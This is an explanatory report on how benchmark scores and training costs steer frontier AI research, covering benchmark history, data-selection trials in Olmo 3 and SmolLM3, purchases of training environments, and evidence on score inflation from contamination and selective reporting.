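# How Benchmark and Cost Measures Shape Frontier AI Research

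## What is the objective function of a research field?

In mathematics, an objective function is the quantity that an optimisation procedure tries to maximise or minimise. The term can also describe how the direction of artificial intelligence (AI) research is set. AI developers judge their work largely by scores on standard tests, called benchmarks, and by the cost of building and running a system. Work that improves these numbers tends to attract staff, computing time and publication. The field as a whole can therefore look as if it is optimising a single number, even though nobody directs it to. *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Benjamin Recht, who likened machine learning practice to "a massively parallel genetic algorithm" that settles on goals where small improvements are possible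 and ignores the rest.

A research objective here is the measure a laboratory or field uses to judge whether a piece of research succeeded. If research works like optimisation, the choice of measure affects what laboratories build. A measure might favour systems that fail unless every output is right, or training methods that leave a model easier to damage.

### Models, training and benchmarks

Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number that sets its strength. These numbers, called parameters or weights, determine the model's outputs. An algorithm sets them during training by running the model on examples, measuring how wrong its predictions are, and adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this a very large number of times.

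Training minimises a number called the loss. A language model predicts text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, the loss on a token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if the model gave it 0.9.

Developers train AI models in stages. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns from billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Post-training then prepares the model for use. It includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and an algorithm makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward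 may come from human ratings or, in maths and coding, from an automatic check of the answer. Inference means running the trained model to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's answer to a question. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Earlier improvements came mostly from larger models and longer pretraining, but since January 2025 they have come increasingly from post-training and extra computation during inference.

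A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) identifies four components: a problem that specifies what the model should predict, a dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a metric, and a public leaderboard. MNIST, a famous early benchmark, scores a model by the share of small images of handwritten digits it identifies correctly. The best methods now reach about 99.87%, so MNIST is of little use for determining which is better.

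The arithmetic is simple. For a model f and n test items, the error is

(1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is the question, yᵢ the correct label, and ℓ a penalty for the gap between the label and the model's answer. If ℓ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, the formula gives the share of wrong answers. To treat this as an estimate of performance on new questions, a researcher normally needs a large enough test, items that are a fair sample of the questions of interest, and a model that has not already learned from them. Language models strain the last condition because they train on much of the internet. As the computer scientist Moritz Hardt points out in his essay *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, evaluators do not know what training data such a model has seen.

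### Three levels of objective

Discussions of what AI developers "optimise for" often conflate three things: the training loss, the score a team uses to choose between designs, and the measure outsiders use to judge the laboratory.

Of these measures, only the training loss directly guides each small update to the model's parameters. People decide which data the model trains on, how large it is and when training stops, and they usually need a different measure to make those decisions. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that a benchmark's metric need not be the same as the loss used in training.

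*Olmo 3* (2025), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, documents its design score in unusual detail. The team wanted to choose data for models with 7 and 32 billion parameters by running trials with at most 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. Models that small do no better than chance on many maths, coding and multiple-choice tests, so accuracy cannot separate a good dataset from a bad one. In these trials the team therefore measured how much probability a model gave to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length, which can improve while accuracy is still at chance. This measure has much the same form as the training loss, but the team computed it only on answers to benchmark questions, so a change of data could lower one without changing the other.

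The team also collected about 23,000 scores from 70 outside models and grouped the benchmarks that ranked those models similarly. It dropped tests that were too noisy to support a decision, and it did not run four held-out benchmarks on Olmo 3 until the model was ready for release. The team did all this to decide what should count as an improvement before it trained the full-size model.

Reviewers, customers and investors apply their own measures. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes how a state-of-the-art benchmark result became necessary, though not sufficient, for acceptance at major machine learning venues. Hardt observes that technology executives now cite their company's score on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, in shareholder presentations. Customers also care about price. These outside judgements are the actual research objective,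 and a laboratory can lower its loss or raise its internal design score without improving how it is judged.

### A laboratory's choice as an optimisation problem

In its simplest form, the laboratory's problem is to choose the project p with the largest gain in score, S(p), among those whose cost, C(p), is within the budget B. The ranking of projects therefore depends on S and B as well as on the projects themselves.

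Suppose a laboratory can fund only one of two projects. Project A is post-training on maths problems, which brings quick gains that soon level off. Project B is additional pretraining on general text, which achieves little on a small budget and much more on a large one. The invented figures below show the gain in points on a maths test and a reading test.

| Budget | Project | Maths | Reading | Average of both tests | Maths only |
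|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | A | +4 | 0 | +2 | +4 |
| $2 million | B | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| $10 million | A | +6 | 0 | +3 | +6 |
| $10 million | B | +4 | +6 | +5 | +4 |

If the score is the average of both tests, A wins with a budget of $2 million and B wins with $10 million. If the budget stays at $10 million but the score counts only maths, A wins again. With a weight of w on maths and 1 − w on reading, A gains 6w points and B gains 4w + 6(1 − w), so A wins when maths carries more than three quarters of the weight. Changing the budget or the weights can change which project wins without making either project better or worse as science.

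Published results contain similar reversals. *Olmo 3* reports that its 32-billion-parameter base model scores higher than Marin 32B, another fully open model, on maths (61.9 to 49.3) and code (39.7 to 30.8), but lower on multiple-choice questions in science and technology (74.5 to 75.9). Ranking the two models overall requires choosing how much each group of tests should count.

*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) treats the problem more formally, replacing a fixed budget with a cost of effort. The laboratory maximises its expected score minus the cost of effort and a penalty for risk. Suppose there is only one activity, each unit of effort adds α points, the benchmark gives those points a weight v, and the cost of effort is ½ca², where a is the amount of effort. The laboratory then does best with a = αv/c, so its effort doubles if v doubles and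 halves if c doubles.

The model also shows why a benchmark designer might not want to weight tasks purely by their importance. If society values a point at w, the best weight in the one-activity case is

v = wx / (x + rs)

where x = α²/c captures how cheaply effort improves the task, s is the variance of the result and r is the laboratory's aversion to risk. When x equals rs, the best weight is half of w. Noise does not change the laboratory's effort at a given weight, because in this model effort has no influence on the variance. It matters because the laboratory bears the risk, and a designer who counts that burden gives noisy tasks less weight.

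Haupt and colleagues then estimated the cost of improvement on each question for a model with 4 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning was the cheapest method for about half of the questions, reinforcement learning for a third, and more pretraining for only 14%. A laboratory trying to maximise its unweighted average score would therefore favour questions that fine-tuning can improve over those that respond best to pretraining. These proportions rest on straight-line fits to a few versions of one small model (only three for pretraining), and they could be quite different at a leading laboratory. Laboratories also have aims that no score captures. The analysis is most useful for the narrower point that equal weights on benchmark questions do not produce equal effort on them.

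### How automatic scoring entered AI

AI research went about thirty years without shared scores. Koch and Peterson, who interviewed 45 people from across the field and analysed 90,000 papers, describe a period of rival schools after the Dartmouth workshop of 1956. Some groups worked on formal logic, others on imitating human thought or on networks inspired by the brain, and they had no agreed way to settle their disputes. Their main funder was the US defence research agency now called DARPA, which gave a few elite groups large grants with few conditions, including $2.2 million to MIT in 1963. Programme managers often lacked the expertise to assess the work they funded. According to a history that DARPA commissioned, they judged it partly by how nervous the presenters seemed and how other grantees reacted.

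This arrangement broke down in the 1980s. Companies had invested heavily in expert systems, programs that reason from hand-written rules, but the technology fell well short of what had been promised, and funding dried up.

In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a competition, formally called the Common Task Framework. Each team would build a system to transcribe an unseen recording. The team with the most correct words would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. Sears's colleague Charles Wayne organised the first contest in 1987, in which a statistical model from the company BBN narrowly beat a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University. Five more teams joined the following year, and the statistical model won decisively. Counting correct words was a crude measure that ignored meaning and which words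 mattered most, but it produced a clear answer after years of argument had failed to.

Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) presents the 1987 test as one of the causes of the collapse in AI funding. Koch and Peterson write instead that the collapse was already under way and that the contest was DARPA's response to it. Their order of events seems more reliable because they interviewed programme managers who introduced the new system.

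The practice soon spread beyond DARPA. David Aha, then a graduate student, created a public repository of datasets, which let researchers rank their algorithms on the same test data (Hardt and Recht, *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, 2021). Early machine learning papers often included a learning curve, a plot of accuracy against the number of training examples, which gave researchers a reason to build algorithms that learn from little data. Koch and Peterson show that tables reporting only accuracy largely replaced these plots, leaving researchers with much less reason to build such algorithms.

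In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into categories, with over 10% lower error than any competitor. Its design was close to that of a 1989 network and differed mainly in size, with 60 million parameters instead of about 10,000. Its creators could train a network this large because they used graphics chips and a dataset of 1.3 million labelled images. Research on neural networks began to grow rapidly the next year, while publication on other methods stagnated.

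Larger networks trained on more data kept scoring higher, and building them became a research strategy known as scaling. Training on next-token prediction removed the need for people to label the data, so developers could use text from across the internet. Researchers then found scaling laws, under which the loss falls predictably as data, parameters and computation grow together. This gave laboratories with enough money a fairly dependable way to improve their results. An Apple scientist told Koch and Peterson that gains from added data and computation might shrink but were at least guaranteed, whereas nobody could predict an intellectual breakthrough. Funding had also shifted toward industry. In 2022, the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion. It is unclear how far benchmarks themselves caused research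 to narrow, since computation became cheaper and datasets grew larger in the same years. Lotfi and colleagues report that models had largely saturated the leading benchmarks by mid-2026, meaning that scores were close to the maximum.

### Goodhart's law

The standard warning about this kind of arrangement is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms: regressional, where choosing the highest scores also selects for lucky errors; extremal, where the measure and the goal may no longer go together at extreme scores; causal, where intervening to raise the measure can break its link with the goal; and adversarial, where people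 with other aims can exploit the measure. The damage depends on how the measure's errors are distributed. Normally distributed errors have only a weak effect, but if extreme errors are common enough, a higher score among the top scorers goes with a worse result.

### Two senses of output fidelity

"Output fidelity" has no settled meaning in debates about these incentives. It can mean correctness, or how closely a system's outputs match what the task requires, such as the right sum or a program that passes its tests. It can also mean fidelity to a reference model, or how closely an altered model's outputs match the original's. Engineers care about fidelity to the original when, for example, they store a model's parameters with fewer bits to save memory. Without a named reference model, "output fidelity" means correctness.

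Reinforcement learning with automatic checks rewards correct answers, while distillation trains a smaller "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher", including any mistakes that the developers fail to filter out.

The two kinds of fidelity can conflict on a single question. If a model gives 398 as the product of 17 and 24, a compressed copy must repeat that error to be faithful to the original, even though the correct answer is 408. A benchmark score can hide such differences, because two models that each get 80% of a test right may still disagree on as many as 40% of the questions.

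## How do benchmark scores decide which research gets done?

Most laboratories don't explain how they choose their projects. Outsiders learn about the role of benchmarks mostly from interviews and from the few developers that document their training in full. The evidence is strongest for decisions made while building a model, because teams use controlled experiments to make them, and weakest for decisions about funding.

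### Acceptance of papers

*The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) reports interviews with eight computer scientists about language model leaderboards. Three worked in natural language processing (NLP), two in human–computer interaction (HCI), two in systems and privacy, and one in another field. All three NLP researchers said that peer reviewers expect a comparison with state-of-the-art models. The HCI, systems and privacy researchers reported no such pressure. HCI reviewers accept papers that use older models, and privacy research depends more on formal proofs.

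One participant said reviewers sometimes asked why a paper had not used a larger model, although no university budget would have covered one. This pressure can also push people towards new topics. An NLP researcher had started looking for tasks that the leaderboards cover badly.

All eight participants distrusted leaderboard rankings but still used them as a rough guide when choosing a model. This finding calls for some caution because five had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study, and seven relied mainly on colleagues' recommendations. Seven also wanted leaderboards to show what each model costs to use.

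The sample was five doctoral students, one master's student and two postdoctoral researchers, recruited through the University of Waterloo and personal contacts. Their accounts show what some researchers believe reviewers want. Establishing that scores cause acceptance would require comparing reviewers' decisions on papers that differ only in their results.

### Trials on small models

Training a large model costs too much for a team to try every idea at full size, so teams test ideas on small models or in short training runs and keep the ideas that score well.

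Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes this process for SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters trained on 11 trillion tokens. The team's rule was "Never change anything unless you've tested that it helps". The team added a change to its baseline if it improved the abilities they were targeting, or if it made the model faster, more stable or able to run in less memory without hurting performance too much. They then tested the next change against the new baseline. The standard trial used a model with 1 billion parameters and took about a day and a half on eight chips. The team ran more than 100 trials. The trials and debugging used 161,280 chip-hours, 58% as many as the main training run.

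Loss alone would have been a poor guide to these choices. A model trained on Wikipedia reaches a lower loss than one trained on ordinary web pages because the next word is easier to predict, not necessarily because the model is more capable. Intuition can fail too, since adding scientific papers, which look like ideal training data, can make small models worse.

The *Olmo 3* team used scores to set the proportions of its training data almost automatically. It trained many models with only 30 million parameters, each on a different mixture of sources and topics, using about five models for every source or topic. It measured how much probability each model gave to the correct answers on a set of benchmark tasks, and fitted an equation for each task that predicted the result from the mixture. It then searched for the mixture w that minimised the average predicted error,

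(1/T) × Σ fₜ(w)

where T is the number of tasks and fₜ(w) is the predicted error on task t. The search also had to avoid repeating any source more than about four to seven times.

The resulting mixture contained far more text about science, mathematics and software than the web does, and more Python code relative to Java. In a trial with a 1-billion-parameter model, the new web mixture improved the average result, though results on 13 of 54 tasks got slightly worse. The team also repeated the search with sets of benchmarks that emphasised question answering, maths or coding, and each search produced a mixture that favoured the emphasised ability. This is direct causal evidence that the choice of benchmarks affects which training data is recommended.

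The team also used benchmark scores to choose specialised data for a later stage, in which the model trained on 100 billion tokens of higher-quality text. For maths, the team considered 25 sources, ran 80 short trials and kept five of the sources. The table shows the gains in those trials on two sets of maths problems, MATH and the easier GSM8K. It combines two closely related TinyMATH sources in one row.

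| Source kept | How the team made it | Gain on MATH | Gain on GSM8K | Share of final mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolmino Math | Reused from the previous model, where its purpose was to raise maths ability as measured by GSM8K | +10.4 | +38.2 | 10.7% |
| TinyMATH | Generated 100 variants of each of 7,500 training problems from MATH | +13.2 | +13.9 | 1.1% |
| CraneMath | Rewrote mathematical web pages with another AI model | +18.5 | +27.4 | 5.6% |
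| MegaMatt | Rewrote a different collection of mathematical web pages | +8.0 | +13.0 | 1.7% |

The trials differed in size, so the rows are not strictly comparable, but the table shows that the team chose data by its effect on particular tests and built TinyMATH from one of those tests' training problems. Maths sources made up about 19% of the final mixture for this stage.

Larger companies appear to work in a similar way. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu et al., 2025) reports that data teams at leading AI companies routinely use small models to make critical decisions about pretraining data. This method assumes that the data that works best for a small model will also work best for a full-size one, which can be false.

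Wang and colleagues trained a model with 125 million parameters on two versions of the same web dataset, one of which had gone through stricter removal of duplicates. At one learning rate (the size of each training update) the looser version won, both on loss and on benchmark accuracy. At a slightly higher learning rate the stricter version won. Their explanation starts from an approximation for how one training step changes the loss on a test set:

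change in loss ≈ −ηa + ½η²b

Here η is the learning rate, a measures how well the update suits the test set, and b measures how steeply the loss curves in the direction of the update. Suppose dataset A has a = 10 and b = 100, and dataset B has a = 8 and b = 20. With η = 0.02, A lowers the loss by 0.18 and B by 0.156. With η = 0.1, A lowers it by 0.5 and B by 0.7. The second term grows faster than the first as η increases, so B overtakes A when η passes 0.05.

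The proposed remedy is to run small trials with a very low learning rate. With this change, the 125-million-parameter model gave nearly the same ranking of 23 ways of preparing data as a carefully tuned 1-billion-parameter model, with a rank correlation above 0.95. Leading models are much larger, so it is uncertain how well the remedy works for them.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes ranking datasets by small models' accuracy or loss as the standard approach. It finds the same weakness in accuracy as the *Olmo 3* team did, and notes that loss on general text predicts later performance poorly. *DataDecide* (2025) tested eight methods that extrapolate from several model sizes, and none gave better decisions for the same computing time than ranking datasets using models of one small size.

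These errors affect which ideas researchers pursue. Hugging Face advises that a team can confidently reject a change that hurts a small model, but that a change that helps needs further testing. Following this advice saves money, but the team would also reject any method that works only at large scale, and would never learn that it works.

### Purchases of training tasks

Since 2024, developers have increasingly used reinforcement learning to train models on tasks that software can grade. They make some of these tasks themselves and buy others. A vendor might supply a copy of a spreadsheet program, a request to build a particular table, and a grader that compares the result with a reference answer. The copied program and the actions a model can take in it are called the "environment".

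For the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain gathered accounts from 18 people at AI laboratories and environment start-ups. Most of those who discussed prices put a task at $200 to $2,000, and contracts often reached six or seven figures per quarter. The news outlet The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* estimates that American data companies sell roughly $500 million worth of data to Chinese laboratories, including environments for fields such as coding, finance and law.

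Vendors said that tasks must be gradable. One founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories focus on "what's valuable and what is quantifiable", and expected demand for office-work tasks to grow quickly for that reason. A researcher pointed out that automatic tests can miss how well a program is designed, because many programs of differing quality pass the same tests.

The training method further limits which tasks are useful. Many reinforcement learning algorithms compare several attempts at one task and reinforce the better ones. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, the algorithm has no better ones to reinforce, so a model can't learn from a task far beyond its ability until it improves on easier tasks. For this reason, several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%, and one suggested dropping a task once the model succeeded in about 70% of attempts.

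Laboratories buy tasks for their commercial value as well as to raise public benchmark scores. One start-up employee estimated that requests for training environments outnumber requests for benchmarks by ten or twenty to one. One interviewee suggested that demand for maths tasks might be shrinking, and a founder said separately that such tasks are easy to create but transfer less well to other abilities. Laboratories can also make more subjective qualities gradable by paying experts to write scoring guides, as ChinaTalk describes for slide presentations. The interviews suggest that automatic grading affects what laboratories work on, because a task without a usable grader cannot be used for this kind of training. However, they do not show how much worthwhile research developers abandon as a result.

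### Launch tables

Developers usually announce a model with a table that compares its scores with those of its rivals. In *Olmo 3*, the table for the main 32-billion-parameter model covers 16 benchmarks and supports the claim that the model is the best fully open one of its size. The model scores 96.2 on MATH, up from its predecessor's 49.2, but its score on PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, is 30.9, down from 37.2.

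Branford and Kraft (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Trap* that the winners of benchmark comparisons gain citations, downloads and public trust, which draws other developers to the same tests. One of their examples is OpenAI's o3 model, which the company promoted in December 2024 partly by citing its result on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems. OpenAI had paid for the creation of the benchmark and kept its funding private until the launch. The case shows that OpenAI valued a good result enough to pay for the test, but it also raises questions about fair testing.

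Launch tables may change the research behind a model, but this is harder to establish. In *Benchmarking for Breakthroughs*, Krier and Wang write that whenever an evaluation becomes widely used, the ability it measures improves. They point to FrontierMath, where the best score rose from 2% to 25% within months of its release in 2024. But models were improving on many tasks at the time, so the score would probably have risen substantially even if nobody had aimed at that test.

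Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) offers two possible explanations. Companies may work on each field separately, for example by buying data for it, so that every release shows gains in all of them. Or a general ability may underlie all the scores. Launch tables could be directing a lot of work if the first explanation is right, but might direct little if the second is. The correlation alone doesn't show which is correct.

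### Funding

The clearest case of a score deciding who received money is still DARPA's speech recognition contest of the 1980s. Modern funding decisions are less transparent. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company, which builds environments to train and test AI agents, raised $40 million from the investment firms Wing VC and 8VC and from insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. These investors evidently expect developers to keep paying for gradable tasks, but nothing in the deal shows that a benchmark score determined who got the money.

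Krier and Wang add that executives at large companies cite Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users vote for the better of two models' answers, and that its rankings influence millions in trading volume. This gives companies a financial reason to care about their rank, but it doesn't show that investors fund research based on those rankings.

### Ideas whose value appears later

All these channels favour work that improves a score soon. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this does hidden harm, which they call an "exaptation tax". In biology, exaptation is when a trait that evolved for one function later becomes important for another. For example, bones that helped early mammals move their jaws became part of the ear. Ideas can also become important for purposes they weren't developed for. Bernhard Riemann developed his non-Euclidean geometry in 1854 with no physical use in mind, and it became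 essential to general relativity about sixty years later.

An idea that looks useless at first can succeed later only if somebody keeps working on it. This is difficult in a field with a single dominant standard, because researchers with low scores struggle to publish and to find jobs. New approaches also start at a disadvantage, since established methods have had years of tuning and have software and chips that suit them. Researchers must therefore make an unfamiliar idea competitive as they introduce it.

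Lotfi and colleagues consider the problem most serious for research on making AI safe, interpretable and aligned with human values. People disagree about what alignment or interpretability requires, and researchers who settle on a convenient measure too early may stop looking for a better one. The problem is less serious in image recognition, where questions such as whether a photograph contains a bird have definite answers, and decades of experience suggest that higher scores usually meant real progress.

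The historical cases support this argument less firmly than they first seem to.

Support vector machines separate categories by drawing the boundary with the widest possible margin. Around 2000 they beat neural networks on the benchmarks of the day, and many researchers switched to them. Lotfi and colleagues call this reasonable at the time but misleading in the long run. But a lack of data and computing power could also explain why neural networks lost then and won later. AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner, was largely an enlarged version of a 1989 design. The earlier scores may have been accurate for small networks, and the mistake was to treat them as a forecast for larger ones. More work on neural networks might have produced better training methods sooner, but it would not have supplied the graphics chips used to train AlexNet.

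Researchers had proposed neural machine translation by 1997, but statistical systems, which learn from patterns in large collections of translated text, dominated until about 2014. Lotfi and colleagues accept that benchmarks eventually confirmed the neural approach, and argue only that they delayed it. The length of any delay is unknown because neural translation also needed more data and faster chips. Lotfi and colleagues also credit the language research community, which had its own standards of evaluation, with sustaining the ideas that led to attention, the central mechanism in today's language models. Machine translation was one of that community's main problems, so the same field is an example both of benchmarks holding back an idea and of a community where new ideas developed.

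In a generative adversarial network, one network produces images while another tries to tell them apart from real ones. "Generative Adversarial Nets", the 2014 paper that introduced the method, did not claim better results than existing methods. One reviewer doubted that it was strong enough for the conference, but the organisers accepted it, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning. If anything, the case counts against a strong version of the argument that benchmark scores decide which research gets done, because reviewers could recognise a promising idea without a record score.

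These examples are also a biased sample, because every one of these ideas eventually succeeded. To estimate how many good ideas benchmarks have eliminated, we would need a sample that includes the ones that disappeared. Lotfi and colleagues concede that nobody can observe those losses. They compare the problem to conservation, where people protect biodiversity without knowing which species will turn out to matter. That is a reasonable argument for caution, but it gives no estimate of how large the loss is.

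### The case for shared scores

The statistician David Donoho attributes much of the field's speed to "frictionless reproducibility", his term for researchers sharing data and code and competing on common challenges. A newcomer can run the best existing system, change one part and see within days whether the result improves. Nobody has to negotiate access or argue about what counts as success, and others can build on the improvement immediately.

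Recht's reply to Donoho describes the field as a genetic algorithm, which captures both the strength and the limits of hill climbing. Hill climbing means making small changes and keeping those that raise the score. SmolLM3's rule for testing changes is an example. This is a very efficient way to search when small steps produce gains, but it doesn't help when early steps bring no visible gain or nobody has defined the score. The researcher Nathan Lambert makes a related point about current benchmarks: "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard" (Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*).

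Shared scores can also help outsiders displace an established approach. When neural translation systems became good enough, their supporters could prove it on the same tests that statistical systems had dominated, without having to persuade senior researchers who had spent their careers on the older approach. Statistical speech recognition replaced hand-written rules in much the same way. Removing benchmarks would not necessarily give unusual ideas a fairer hearing, since DARPA's managers relied partly on personal impressions before they had scores.

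Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, fits both accounts. Lotfi and colleagues trace its design to ideas from machine translation that were developed without biology in mind. Krier and Wang stress that it depended on CASP, a long-running prediction contest, as the accepted test of success. The contest gave the developers a clear target and everyone else a reason to believe the result, though it did not produce the original idea.

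### Has research narrowed?

Bibliometric studies, which look for patterns across many publications, have found concentration in AI research. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues found that from 2015 to 2020, machine learning researchers working on a given task increasingly relied on fewer datasets, and that a small number of elite institutions had created many of the most used ones. A 2020 study of 110,000 AI papers by Joel Klinger and colleagues, which Lotfi and colleagues cite, found that the diversity of topics had stopped growing. It also found that research involving private companies was less diverse but more influential than academic research.

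These are correlations, and they predate the current generation of language models. Concentration on a few datasets is roughly what we would expect if benchmarks steer research, but it could also arise because some datasets are simply better. The narrowing of topics has even more possible causes. Lotfi and colleagues mention the cost of computing, the growing role of industry and the convergence of many researchers on methods that worked. A stronger study would follow similar topics over time and compare those that gained a prominent benchmark with those that did not.

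Lotfi and colleagues also cite an analysis of 65 million papers, patents and other products, in which small teams more often disrupted existing lines of work and large teams more often developed them. If benchmarks favour large, well-funded teams, disruptive work might become rarer. Each step of this argument is plausible, but the analysis covered many fields and did not measure the effect of benchmarks.

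### Proposals to widen what counts

Lotfi and colleagues do not want to abandon benchmarks. Their main suggestion is that conferences should judge papers under several standards at once and accept the best under each, instead of merging everything into one ranking. Suppose a conference has two places and scores three papers out of ten:

| Paper | Novelty | Benchmark result | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
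| X | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Y | 6 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Z | 4 | 9 | 6.5 |

Suppose a conference judges three papers, X, Y and Z, by two standards and has room for two of them. If it ranks them by their average score, it accepts Y and Z. If it takes the best paper under each standard, it accepts X and Z. The drawback of the second method is that it rejects Y, a solid paper that does well on both standards. Lotfi and colleagues also suggest choosing at random among papers of nearly equal quality, because reviewers under time pressure tend to rely on the same easily checked signals, such as benchmark performance.

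They also propose venues and long-term funding for work that current benchmarks cannot assess. This could shelter poor research, so they would still require the work to show rigour, clarity or originality. Support would last for a limited time, and funders would later check what came of it. Some of the work would still fail. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* already follows part of this approach by judging papers on correctness and significance without requiring benchmark gains.

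Krier and Wang would keep benchmarks central to AI research but let government choose more of them. They argue that companies prefer tests related to their products, while academics prefer specialised tasks that lead to publications. Their proposed US office, TELOS, would pay outside experts to build evaluations for neglected public problems and would host the leaderboards. A one-year pilot would cost $50 million: $5 million for each of five evaluations and $25 million for operations. One evaluation could test whether AI systems can predict from early data if a drug will succeed in its final clinical trials. It would use a large shared set of past trials that no single company has reason to assemble.

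The cost is small compared with training leading models, and the evidence from *Olmo 3* suggests that a new target can change what developers do if they adopt it. It is uncertain whether they would, because a laboratory might report a score on a government test without moving staff or computing time towards it. Krier and Wang would measure the pilot's success partly by whether leading laboratories use the evaluations and whether scores start to improve, so they could count it as a success before any patient or scientist had benefited. They also look for problems with a clear objective and plenty of data. These criteria would suit drug trials but exclude many of the questions that most concern Lotfi and colleagues, because researchers have yet to agree on what a good result would be.

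## Do gains on the targeted benchmarks carry over to other work?

When a developer tries to raise a model's score on a benchmark, the model may gain an ability that is useful in other work. For example, a model that learns to check its working on school maths problems should also make fewer mistakes in a spreadsheet. But the score can also rise without the ability improving.

### How a score rises without the ability

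Test questions or answers sometimes get into the training data, which researchers call contamination. This can happen by accident, since models train on so much of the internet. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 correctly filled in masked answers from MMLU in 57% of cases, well above chance.

A developer can also tune a model to the format of a test without showing it any of the questions. The developer might train the model on thousands of similar problems, or teach it to lay out its answers the way the grader requires. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this "training on the test task". The TinyMATH data in *Olmo 3*, which the team generated from MATH's training problems, is an example. Such training probably teaches some real maths too, so it is hard to say how much of the gain is genuine.

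A model's benchmark score can change substantially with the test setup. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes an Epoch AI analysis in which one model scored from 74% to 80% on the same science questions, depending on the settings. On SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, changing only the scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) moved one model's score by up to 15 percentage points.

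Selective reporting, which doesn't change the model, is when a company runs many tests, or tests many versions of a model, and publishes the results that look best.

New questions in the same format can expose contamination, but a model tuned to that format will do well on them too. Detecting score inflation from such tuning requires a different kind of task.

### Reported and unreported benchmarks

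*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) looked for inflated scores by comparing benchmarks that developers advertise with benchmarks they don't. The team came from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind, whose models the study covers, also paid for the work.

Their method places models and benchmarks on one scale by fitting the equation

score = σ(α(C − D))

to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps every score between 0% and 100%. If a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%.

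Ho and colleagues counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if at least one of eight leading developers had published a score on it. Unreported benchmarks tend to be newer and harder, so the team kept only benchmarks from 2024 or later. They then compared nine reported benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, with ten unreported ones, such as tests of story writing and game playing.

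The team then estimated each model's capability twice, once from the reported benchmarks and once from the unreported ones. Estimates from separate fits can't be compared directly, so both fits included one shared benchmark to put them on the same scale. The team repeated the calculation with different shared benchmarks and averaged the results. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks than on the unreported ones.

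The scale is relative, with zero set at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. GPT-4, from March 2023, is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65, so 0.12 is about a ninth of the distance between them. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, so 0.12 is roughly two and a half months of progress. The paper's figure is a sixth of a year, or two months, which fits the faster rate of 0.69 units a year it reports after April 2024.

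Inflation of 0.12 units is small compared with several years of progress but large compared with the gaps between rivals. OpenAI's o3 is at 2.51, so 0.12 units is most of the difference between o3 and GPT-5, and the ten best models were all within about 0.2 units of each other. Ho and colleagues also fitted a formula that converts capability into the length of software task a model can handle, measured by how long the task takes a person. That length grows by a factor of e^3.69 per unit, so 0.12 units corresponds to tasks about 56% longer. Inflation of this size could change which company appears to lead if it affected some companies' scores more than others'.

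The difference could also be due to chance. For each shared benchmark, the team divided the benchmarks at random 100 times and checked how often a random division gave a gap as large as the real one. The p-values averaged 0.22 and ranged from 0.1 to 0.37, all above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

This doesn't rule out inflation, because with only 19 benchmarks a moderate effect could easily go undetected. The sorting is also rough, because a company can train for a test without reporting its score, which would make the two groups look alike. The dataset also leaves out systems built for a single benchmark, such as specialised agents for SWE-bench Verified, where we would expect the most targeting.

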